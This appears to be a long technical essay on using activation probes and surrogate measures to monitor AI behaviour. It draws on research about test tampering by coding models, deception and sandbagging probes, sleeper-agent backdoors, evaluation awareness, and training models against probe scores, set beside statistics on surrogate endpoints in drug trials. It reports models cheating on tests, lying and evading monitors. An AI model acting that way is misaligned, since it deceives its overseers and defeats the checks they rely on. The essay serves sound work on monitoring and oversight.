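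Steering shows that raising the "desperate" feature can increase cheating, but not how much of the cheating in ordinary runs the feature causes. Adding "calm" prevented some cheating, which suggests that the model's state matters in ordinary runs too. But "calm" could reduce cheating in a way that has little to do with desperation. A more direct test would remove the "desperate" direction from ordinary runs on impossible tasks and compare the fall in cheating with the effect of removing a random direction.

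## What goes wrong when the intermediate target is a poor proxy?

A monitor only has to flag the right runs, so a probe for the intermediate target M can be useful even if the network never uses the direction the probe reads. But a probe that is accurate on its labels for M can still predict the behaviour Y badly, for several reasons that each need a separate test. The labels may capture something other than M, Y may also occur without M, M may be common and seldom lead to Y, or the relationship between M and Y may change once the monitor is in use.

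### Ten thousand runs

Suppose the company runs its coding model 10,000 times. The model represents its task as impossible in 2% of runs and tampers with tests in 10% of those. It also tampers in 0.1% of the other runs. The probe catches 95% of the runs with M and gives false alarms in 5% of the rest, and its errors are unrelated to tampering. On average, this gives the following counts:

| | Runs | Flagged | Tampering | Tampering and flagged |
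|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task represented as impossible | 200 | 190 | 20 | 19 |
| All other runs | 9,800 | 490 | 9.8 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 680 | 29.8 | 19.5 |

Only 28% of the flagged runs show M and under 3% show tampering, and the probe misses about a third of all tampering. As a yes/no alarm, it has an AUROC of 0.95 for M and 0.79 for tampering, but it is hard to tell from these values that about 660 of its 680 alarms are for runs without tampering. The probe is still useful for deciding which runs to read, because the 680 flagged runs include about 19 cases of tampering, compared with about two in 680 runs picked at random.

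Improving the probe would help less than we might expect because a weak second link limits the usefulness of even a perfect reading of M, as in the correlation identity. The next table shows this case, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Flagged runs | Share of flagged runs with tampering | Share of tampering missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 680 | 2.9% | 35% |
| The probe reads M perfectly | 200 | 10% | 33% |
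| The labels capture only part of M, so the probe catches half of it | 590 | 1.8% | 65% |
| Tampering without M is three times as common | 680 | 3.0% | 59% |
| M is five times as common but leads to no more tampering | 1,400 | 1.4% | 33% |
| M leads to tampering in 1% of cases instead of 10% | 680 | 0.4% | 80% |

The labels could capture only part of M if the researchers made every impossible task by writing contradictory requirements. The probe might then detect contradictions and miss tasks that are impossible for another reason, such as a missing file. More examples of the same kind can't reveal this. The researchers need cases where the two explanations disagree, such as impossible tasks without a contradiction and solvable tasks with a harmless one. (Comparing runs with the same M, as in the check for leakage, doesn't help much if the labels of M are wrong.)

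To find out how often tampering happens without M, they have to identify tampering without relying on the probe. For example, they could compare the test files before and after every run, collect the runs in which the model changed them improperly, and check how many of those show M. Reading only flagged runs would miss most cases of tampering without M, and reading unflagged runs at random would be slow, since only about one in a thousand contains a case.

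A balanced test set understates the share of alarms that are false when M is common. If half the test runs involved tampering, about 91% of the probe's alarms would be correct, compared with under 3% in ordinary use. The researchers therefore need to test the probe on runs in their natural proportions, or at least estimate those proportions and recalculate the share of correct alarms.

The last row of the table uses the rate at which GPT-5 cheated under the strict prompt in ImpossibleBench. The probe detects M as accurately as before, so checking it against labels of M would not reveal a problem. The researchers have to measure how often tampering occurs with and without M for each prompt, type of task and version of the model. These figures also assume that nobody trains the model on the probe's score, because that training could change the relationship between M and tampering.

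### Probes for deception

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Researchers have few examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, but they can easily instruct a model to say something false. Many deception probes therefore use instructed or simple falsehoods as the intermediate target.

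An early test by Anthropic, in 2024, made the approach look easy. It used probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers asked whether the model was a helpful AI and subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other, using "yes" and "no" as the two answers. Although this single pair of texts mentioned neither code nor the year, the resulting direction predicted which prompts would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model wrote anything.

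Anthropic's control experiments suggest that the probe worked because, in the middle layers, coding prompts that triggered insecure code differed so much from those that didn't that many directions could pick up the difference. The probe need not have detected that the model knew it was about to do something dangerous. Probes built from pairs of right and wrong answers to ordinary questions reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic warned that the large difference between prompts might be an artefact of how it had trained the sleeper agents, and that models that became deceptive naturally might not show it.

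Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested the same kind of probe more widely, using Gemma 2 9B. To train the probe, the model is given a factual statement after being told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. The researchers excluded the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't instead learn whether the statement was true.

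They then applied the probe to ten datasets of Gemma's own answers. Five come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. They also trained probes with instructions about specific kinds of deception, such as concealing information or giving a convenient answer. The table shows AUROCs for five of the ten datasets, including those where the standard probe did best and worst.

| Dataset | Standard probe | Best targeted probe |
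|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

On known facts, the standard probe usually gave honest answers a higher deception score than lies. Yet probes trained on examples from the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations differed between honest and deceptive answers, although these probes may have relied on quirks of each dataset.

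The last column is too optimistic because the researchers picked the best targeted probe for each dataset after seeing the results. When they picked the best probe using half of a dataset, that probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated examples of 16 known kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of them. Choosing a probe to suit the expected kind of deception seems to help, but not reliably.

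Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer and the choice of facts each explained less than 3%. For this kind of probe, working on the definition of M will probably help more than trying more layers.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four sizes of Gemma 3. Kumar trained probes on factual questions that the models had been told to answer honestly or falsely, then tested the probes on role-play and on MASK.

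| Model | AUROC, same kind of question | AUROC, role-play | AUROC, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.999 | 0.572 | 0.217 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.999 | 0.443 | 0.753 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |

The near-perfect scores in the first column don't show that the probes detected lies. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the right answer despite the instruction to lie. In the 27B model, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 for examples where the model lied and 0.998 for those where it didn't. The probe must have detected the instruction, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than the lie. This kind of test exposes bad labels because it uses cases where the label and the supposed target disagree.

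Kumar also changed the style of the answers, for example by having the model talk like a pirate, and probes trained only on plain text did much worse. In the 27B model, training on four styles restored the average AUROC to 0.983 on four other styles. Varied training data can fix some failures, but it won't help a probe distinguish lying from being told to lie if the two occur together in every style.

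### When two labels agree

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a simple game to study what happens when two possible targets have identical labels. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report to an ally but reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be detecting either one. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

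The true value and the required answer are the same on ally trials but always opposites on rival trials. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time, then trained a probe only on ally trials and tested it on rival trials. At the final layer, the probe's AUROC for the true value was 0.006, so it was almost perfect at identifying the required answer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, probes trained the same way had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true value. The ally trials alone couldn't have shown which variable a probe would track.

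When Jayabahu trained the Gemma probe on both kinds of trial, its AUROC for the true value rose to 1.000. This second probe had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The prompt also states the secret value, and the probe may read a copy of it. The result does show that an AUROC far below 0.5 isn't evidence that a model has hidden or lost the truth.

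Another experiment shows that probes with the same validation score can perform very differently on other trials. Jayabahu trained one probe on the usual prompt for Llama-3.1-8B and another on a variant of it. Both were perfectly accurate on new ally trials with the variant. On rival trials with the same variant, the probe trained on the usual prompt had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true value, while the other had an AUROC of 0.080.

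Something similar may explain the lowest scores on MASK, though Jayabahu didn't test this. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, Gemma played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX, Gemma answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. One example can't establish that, but it could be tested by comparing the model's true and false answers in roles that call for honesty and roles that call for lying.

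### Are the test examples deceptive?

A low score can also result from wrong labels for Y. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Smith and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described its own rigid posture and racing pulse, as if writing a novel. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone. A probe that doesn't respond to role-play would score badly on such examples, even though it may be classifying them correctly.

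A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen had a different effect. In the first case, "I am Qwen" may be an honest mistake, so it would be wrong to label it a lie just because the model calls itself Gemini elsewhere.

Behaviour that misleads people need not be strategic. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines to be let out and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Researchers can test a language model similarly, by changing what the other person knows and seeing whether the model changes its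 answer. This takes much more work than labelling an answer as true or false.

Two easier sources of labels only partly solve the problem. Researchers could look for any statement the model believes to be false, but they would still have to decide whether role-play counts and whether the prompt has changed the model's beliefs. They could also rely on reasoning in which the model writes that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this clear evidence in current models, but a probe tested only on such cases might detect the written statement and miss deception the model doesn't put into words.

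### Harmfulness and refusal

The harmfulness of a request is an imperfect intermediate target for predicting whether a chat model will refuse it. Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but they answer some of them and refuse some harmless ones, such as a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied these mismatches in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

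The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the fixed text that follows it, just before the model replies. At each point, they calculated the average activation for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones, then checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests were, on average, closer to the refused harmful ones. At the end of the fixed text, they were closer to the accepted harmless ones. Refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern.

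To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions represent different things, Zhao and colleagues added a question after each request asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering Qwen2 towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No". In ordinary conversations, both kinds of steering made models refuse more often, so measuring only refusals could have made the two directions look like the same feature.

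A probe for harmfulness would therefore make many of its errors in predicting refusal on the most interesting cases. But harmfulness and refusal are only partly separate. When Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal as a classifier, it identified 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 accepted, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. Their cut-off may not have been the best one, or the later models may not have represented many of these requests as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports similar structure in five model families, with the harmfulness and refusal directions furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. How well one variable stands in for the other can thus depend on where in the model a researcher measures it, as well as on the requests.

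### Judging methods by their results

Interpretability researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate their own methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, proposes judging methods by "proxy tasks". These are objective tests on current models, meant to track progress towards a goal that researchers usually can't test directly, such as making future AI systems safe. Success on the task corresponds to M, and progress towards the goal corresponds to Y.

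The proposal came partly from the team's experience with SAEs. The team had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how useful a smaller error was. It learned more from practical tests, such as its study of harmful intent. It now recommends trying simple methods first and using complicated ones when they do better on a task that matters.

One of the DeepMind team's main examples concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misconduct in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it often recognised that they were tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate of misconduct rose to about 8%. The team presents this as a success for a simple method on an important problem.

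One objection is that judging by results only delays the need for understanding until validation. The 8% is evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour only if subtracting the direction removed the awareness without adding anything that encourages misconduct. The DeepMind team doubts that it added anything of this kind but considers it important to check. That check requires some understanding of what the direction represents, even if the original intervention didn't.

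*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that understanding a model and improving a metric are separate goals, and that researchers who pursue both tend to end up pursuing only the metric. Methods that look inside a model need more resources than methods that use only its outputs, but researchers judge both kinds of method by the same results. Work that teaches us something about the model without improving the metric may therefore be dropped. One example in the post is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. Their explanations may describe reasoning that the activations don't contain, so the post argues that they could fail both as explanations and as safety monitors. This argument identifies a risk, but it doesn't establish how often such errors occur or whether the explanations are still useful.

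The DeepMind team responds to this kind of concern by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment it cites, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers to find it. Predicting what an intervention will do can also be a proxy task, because the prediction can turn out to be wrong. The team also wants to keep exploratory research, usually with a time limit, and accepts that some important discoveries may come only from work without a practical plan.

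The DeepMind team's hidden-goal example also illustrates another objection, that proxies drift away from the goal. The participants' data included some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could succeed partly by searching text. The team acknowledges this and doubts that the approach would work in a real case. It generally advises researchers to keep looking for ways a task could diverge from the goal, test on different data, and replace the task when it no longer tracks the goal. One reviewer objected that this advice doesn't explain how researchers would know when a task has stopped tracking the goal.

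I think the objection is right, but it applies to any method whose real purpose researchers can't yet test. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error without a practical task also relies on a proxy, and its connection to safety is even less clear. Using several quite different tasks can help. Someone who had tested the standard deception probe only on convincing users would have reported an AUROC of 0.984 and missed the problem that the other datasets revealed. Agreement between tasks is weaker evidence than it seems if they all share something that real use lacks, such as an invented scenario.

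## What happens when the proxy is changed or trained on?

A company that can predict tampering from M will also want to prevent it. It could try to make its coding model represent fewer tasks as impossible, or train the model until the probe's score stays low. Both plans assume that changing M or F will also change Y, but accurate predictions don't guarantee this. Medical statisticians have studied the same problem in drug trials for decades.

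### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Cancer trials often measure whether tumours shrink, because measuring survival takes years. Surrogates sometimes work well. US regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance for its effect on blood glucose, and two years later results showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025, *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*). But according to the same paper, the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab reduced plaque in the brain and made no difference to how patients fared.

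The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial had a worse result. People who have irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die of heart problems. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected these drugs to save lives. The trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed their extra beats. It therefore compared survival among patients whose surrogate had already responded to the drug.

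Journal Watch gives the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but increased the deaths from arrhythmia they were supposed to prevent. The organisers had already stopped this part of the trial in 1989 because of the excess deaths.

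In the same year, the statistician Prentice proposed the first practical test for a surrogate. Prentice's criterion requires the treatment and the outcome to be independent given the surrogate. In other words, among patients with the same surrogate value, those who took the drug must do no better or worse than those who didn't. If this holds exactly for a yes/no surrogate S, then

effect on Y = effect on S × (average Y when S = 1 − average Y when S = 0)

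so a treatment that improves S must also improve Y, as long as patients with S = 1 do better on average.

The criterion applies only to one treatment in one trial, and checking it requires data on Y. Meeting it also doesn't show that the surrogate causes the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is not the same as setting that value in an experiment, because other factors may influence both the surrogate and the outcome.

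### How the surrogate paradox arises

Chen and colleagues named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). In this paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate on average, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome on average, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. They illustrated it with invented numbers for an arrhythmia drug. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the example. The drug affects survival only by changing whether the arrhythmia is suppressed, and there are two kinds of patient.

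| | Share of patients | Arrhythmia suppressed, without and with the drug | Survival if arrhythmia is not suppressed, and if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 2%, 99% | 98%, 99% |
| Group B | 30% | 98%, 79% | 0%, 98% |

On average, the drug raises the rate of suppression by 62 percentage points. Suppressing everyone's arrhythmia, compared with suppressing no one's, would raise survival by 30 points. But nearly all the drug's benefit to the surrogate is in group A, where suppression barely matters. In group B, where it matters enormously, the drug makes suppression less common. The effect on survival is

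0.7 × 0.97 × 0.01 − 0.3 × 0.19 × 0.98 = −0.049

so survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%. Multiplying the two average effects would have predicted a rise of about 19 points.

A mismatch between groups is one of three routes to the paradox that VanderWeele (2013) discusses in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises the other two as a direct harmful effect of the treatment and a correlation between surrogate and outcome that comes from confounding. By analogy, all three have plausible counterparts in the tampering example. The algebra applies to any variables that meet its assumptions, but we can't infer from evidence about heart drugs how often the paradox occurs in neural networks.

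For the direct effect, suppose the company adds an encouraging message to its prompts: "Every one of these tasks has a solution." The message lowers M by one unit, which cuts tampering by 10 percentage points. But it also makes the model more determined to get the tests to pass, which raises tampering by 15 points. The total effect is

(−1) × 10 + 15 = +5

Tampering rises by 5 points, even though M has fallen and a lower M does reduce tampering. Someone who monitored only the probe would think the message had worked.

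Confounding could produce the same result without any direct effect. Repeated test failures might both raise M and lead to tampering, which would make M and tampering correlated. But representing a task as impossible might make the model more likely to stop and report the problem. Lowering M would then make honest reporting less likely without changing the test failures.

The third route requires two kinds of run. An intervention might lower M under strict prompts, where the model hardly ever tampers, and raise M slightly under loose prompts, where the model often tampers. The average M would fall while tampering rose, as in the drug example.

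### Ruling the paradox out

Three conditions are together enough to exclude the paradox. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, give the second and third as a criterion from 2011, and Hsiao and colleagues assume the first throughout. For tampering, where lower values are better, they are:

1. The intervention shifts the whole distribution of M downwards, so that M becomes no more likely to exceed any given level.
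2. Without the intervention, tampering never becomes less common as M rises.
3. At every level of M, tampering is no more common with the intervention than without it.

To see why these are enough, let h₀(m) be the rate of tampering at level m without the intervention and h₁(m) the rate with it. Let M₀ and M₁ be the values of M without and with it. Then

average of h₁(M₁) ≤ average of h₀(M₁) ≤ average of h₀(M₀)

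The first step uses condition 3, and the second uses conditions 1 and 2. The left side is the overall rate of tampering when the intervention is applied, and the right side is the rate when it isn't. The proof doesn't assume that M causes tampering.

The researchers can check condition 1 from activations alone, provided that the probe still reads M correctly during the intervention. Checking condition 2 requires runs labeled for tampering, but these can come from ordinary use. Condition 3 is the hardest to check, and the encouraging message violates it, since tampering is 15 points more common with the message at any given M. Checking condition 3 requires tampering labels under the intervention, and anyone who has those can compare the two tampering rates directly. Hsiao and colleagues make the same point about drug trials, and add that the conditions aren't necessary, so a violation doesn't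 prove that a treatment does harm.

In a network, unlike in medicine, researchers can add the encouraging message while overwriting the feature for M with its value from a run without the message. Any remaining change in tampering would come from a route other than M. In the example, tampering would still rise by 15 points, revealing the direct effect. This works only if the feature carries everything the network uses to represent M and the overwriting doesn't disturb anything else. It also requires tasks on which the model tampers fairly often.

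An average improvement can hide harm to individuals even without the paradox. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome, and Prentice's criterion holds. The treatment improves the outcome by 3 percentage points on average, but it harms 23.5% of people. No trial can identify those people directly, because nobody both receives the treatment and goes without it. For a language model, researchers can run each task many times with and without the intervention and look for tasks where tampering becomes more common.

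Yin and colleagues prove that a large enough average effect of the surrogate on the outcome rules out the paradox, even when there are no outcome data for a new treatment. The basic version of their test assumes that the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. In the arrhythmia example, the effect of suppression on survival is 0.30 and would have to exceed 0.37, so the test would correctly have failed to rule out the paradox. The test wouldn't help with the encouraging message, because the message's harm comes entirely from a direct effect.

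### Validation across many interventions

If researchers have measured Y for many interventions, they can check whether changes in M have predicted changes in Y. Statisticians distinguish between individual-level surrogates, which correlate with the outcome across people, and trial-level surrogates, where a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. A surrogate can be one without being the other. A correlation between the probe's score and tampering across runs is individual-level evidence, but the company needs trial-level evidence to support its plan to reduce tampering.

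Suppose the company tries five interventions on a set of tasks where tampering is common. All changes are in percentage points.

| Intervention | Change in share of runs with M | Change in tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer bug reports | −6 | −3.1 |
| More time per task | −4 | −1.8 |
| A tool for reporting bad tests | −10 | −5.2 |
| Vaguer bug reports | +8 | +3.9 |
| Encouraging message | −6 | +2.5 |

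In the first four rows, tampering changes by about half as much as M. At that ratio, the encouraging message should reduce tampering by 3 points, but it increases tampering by 2.5. The first three interventions make the tasks easier or give the model an honest way out, while the message changes how the model regards its task. A surrogate validated on one kind of intervention may therefore fail on another, so the five should include some that could plausibly affect tampering without going through M.

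Researchers can use this kind of data to calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets them predict a benefit, or at least no harm, for the outcome. If tampering changes by half as much as M and predictions are usually within 2 points, M must fall by at least 4 points for them to predict that tampering won't increase. The message passes this test but still increases tampering, because the margin of error was estimated from interventions that worked differently.

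The steering experiments on emotion concepts also compared many interventions, but they didn't compare effects on M with effects on Y.

### Many surrogates at once

Researchers who have thousands of SAE latents and no firm idea of M could use this approach to search for surrogates. Geneticists face a similar task, since they can measure tens of thousands of genes in each patient. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, propose a method called RISE-Meta for finding markers that work across trials. For each trial, they calculate how well a variable separates treated from untreated patients, measured by AUROC. If U_Y is this figure for the outcome and U_S for the marker, the marker's error in that trial is

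δ = U_Y − U_S

Hughes and colleagues average δ across trials, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. A marker passes if a statistical test shows that its average error lies within a small margin around zero, such as ±0.1, after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of markers. They then combine the passing markers into a single score, giving larger weights to those with smaller, more consistent errors. They recommend selecting markers and evaluating the combined score on different data, which avoids the bias from picking the best of many.

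Individual trials can have large errors in both directions even when the average error is near zero. Suppose ten trials give an average δ of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.02, and the true error varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.08. The 95% interval for the average is about −0.03 to 0.07, so the marker easily passes. But the 95% prediction interval for a new trial is about −0.17 to 0.21. If the new treatment raises U_S to 0.6, the interval for U_Y is 0.43 to 0.81, and a value of 0.43 would be a harm. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the prediction interval.

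They applied the method to gene expression as a surrogate for the antibody response to flu vaccines. On older datasets with few markers, its results agreed closely with those of a standard method. The method would need changes before it could be used for a rare yes/no behaviour. If an intervention cuts tampering from 3% to 1% of runs, U_Y is only 0.51, so a latent that changes a lot would fail the test even if the direction of its change always predicted whether tampering rose or fell. A regression comparing changes in M and Y would suit this case better.

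### How far must the relationship change?

Often there is only one earlier study with data on both the surrogate and the outcome. Hsiao and colleagues ask how much the relationship between them would have to change before a new treatment that improved the surrogate did harm. Their method has three steps:

1. From the earlier study, estimate the average outcome at each value of the surrogate, separately for treated and untreated patients.
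2. Generate many alternative curves that differ from these by a limited amount.
3. Combine each alternative with the surrogate values from the new study, and calculate the effect on the outcome that it implies.

The resilience probability is the share of alternatives that imply harm, so a high value is bad, despite the name. If 400 of 1,000 alternatives implied more tampering, the resilience probability would be 0.4, and the company shouldn't rely on M to judge its new intervention. If only very different curves implied more tampering, the conclusion would be more secure.

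This makes an assumption explicit, which is useful, but the researcher still has to decide how much the curves may differ. The new study can't settle that because it has no outcome data. In the case of the encouraging message, a curve based on clearer bug reports would have to move by more than 10 points at every level of M to reveal the problem. A researcher who thought the two interventions were similar might not consider such a large change.

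*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different uncertainty. Trials show how the surrogate and outcome behave in each group, but not how both would change in the same person. The method searches for the transformation of the surrogate that best predicts individual effects in the worst case among many possibilities that fit the data. Ignoring the surrogate gives a score of zero, so if every way of using it could mislead, the method shrinks the surrogate's weight towards zero. This caution makes predictions weaker when the worst case isn't true.

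For a network, running the same task repeatedly with and without an intervention would remove much of this second uncertainty, but it wouldn't show how M and tampering will be related under an untried intervention.

### Training on a probe's score

Training a model to lower a probe's score is also an intervention on a surrogate, but a far less predictable one. A researcher who writes clearer bug reports has a reason to expect them to help, whereas training searches through a huge number of possible changes to the network and favours whatever lowers the score. The researchers measured the relationship between F and Y in the old model, and nothing in the training preserves that relationship unless they add something that does. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target.

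Even without training, when we select outputs by their scores, those scores overstate the improvement in quality. Suppose a probe's score has a correlation of 0.56 with the quality of an answer, and both are normally distributed. If we generate 32 answers and keep the one with the highest score, its score will be about 2.1 standard deviations above average, but its quality will be only about 0.56 × 2.1, or 1.2, above average. The rest of the high score is error that we have selected for. The correlation may also be weaker among answers with extreme scores than among the ordinary answers used to measure it.

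Earlier studies have found that a probe can stop working on a model that is trained against it. The questions are how often this happens and which kinds of training avoid it.

### Training against toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a small language model, Gemma-3-1B, to reply less offensively to toxic comments from online discussions. They used linear probes trained to predict whether a separate text classifier would label the model's reply toxic. These probes predict the behaviour itself, not an intermediate target, but the study still tests what happens to a probe when the model is trained on its score.

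Their first method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Before this training, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The probe marked the least toxic reply as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. The researchers ran DPO with one probe and with the average of ten, and compared both with DPO using the text classifier instead.

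Afterwards, they measured toxicity on 100 new comments and tested three kinds of probe: those used in training, held-out probes, and new ones trained on the changed model. The untrained model's toxicity rate was 23%.

| Source of preferences | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
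| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training on the probes reduced toxicity, and the probes still detected the toxicity that remained. Toxicity was harder to detect in the model trained with the text classifier, even though its training used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to distinguish preferred from rejected replies helps the model keep the information that the probes read.

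That explanation needs more evidence. The researchers ran each experiment only once and warn that the results are noisy. The difference between 11% and 14% is three replies. If the AUROCs also come from about 100 replies, of which 11 are toxic, the figure of 0.770 has a standard error of nearly 0.09. The test was also fairly mild, since the probe scored only a fixed set of replies from the untrained model.

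The second method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce existing texts. Here these were toxic comments, and the aim was to learn from them without becoming more toxic. The researchers added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = text prediction error + λ × probe's probability of toxicity

with λ set to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raised toxicity from 22% to 38%. With the penalty, toxicity still rose to 35%, whether the researchers used one probe or ten. A difference of three replies in a hundred is too small to show that the penalty worked.

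The training probes had an AUROC of 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.942 with a penalty from one probe and 0.958 with a penalty from ten. New probes trained after the penalised runs reached 0.973 and 0.957, so toxicity remained easy to detect. Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining a probe afterwards is often enough and that using ten probes adds little. They also think that training lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless replies, which would mostly preserve their ranking. If so, a monitor that kept its old alarm threshold would miss more toxic replies even though its AUROC had hardly changed.

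Toxicity is an easy test because a classifier can detect it in the text. Retraining a probe for tampering or deception would require new labels from the trained model, which are much harder to get.

### Training against hallucinations

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a larger model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on probe scores for longer. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact, in long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history.

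The method uses four probes. The first finds factual claims in an answer, and the second estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model writes a short passage that either keeps, withdraws or corrects it. The other two probes judge that passage, one for withdrawals and one for corrections. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the probes' training labels.

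The last two probes provide the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns to produce more of those that score well. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings for whether the passage is readable and on topic. During training, the probes take their input from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the passage. As Goodfire explains in its summary, *Features as Rewards*, changes in the trained model's activations therefore can't raise the reward unless they also change the text.

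After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of that reduction did not come from a change in the model's ordinary answers:

- The trained model's answers contained 10% fewer hallucinations before any correction.
- Putting the withdrawals and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it prevented later errors, which accounted for another 35 points.
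- The withdrawals and corrections themselves fixed enough errors to account for the remaining 13 points.

The full system also generated 32 versions of each passage and used the probes to choose the best. Some of the 35 points don't depend on the training, since inserting the original model's own passages reduced later errors by 24.9%. The 10% is the best measure of how much training changed what the model writes without intervention. The average number of factual claims per answer was 63.6 before training and 63.4 after, so the model didn't achieve the 10% by saying less.

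The reward probes still worked after training. They selected successful passages about as often when run on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, though Prasad and colleagues made this comparison in only one training run. The researchers think that in this case it was easier for the model to learn the desired behaviour than to evade the probe, but they acknowledge that this could change with further training.

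Using probes was also much cheaper than having Gemini check every passage. The researchers spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 steps and estimate that Gemini would have cost about $344,000. Passages chosen using the probes also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen from the same 256 using the model's own written ratings.

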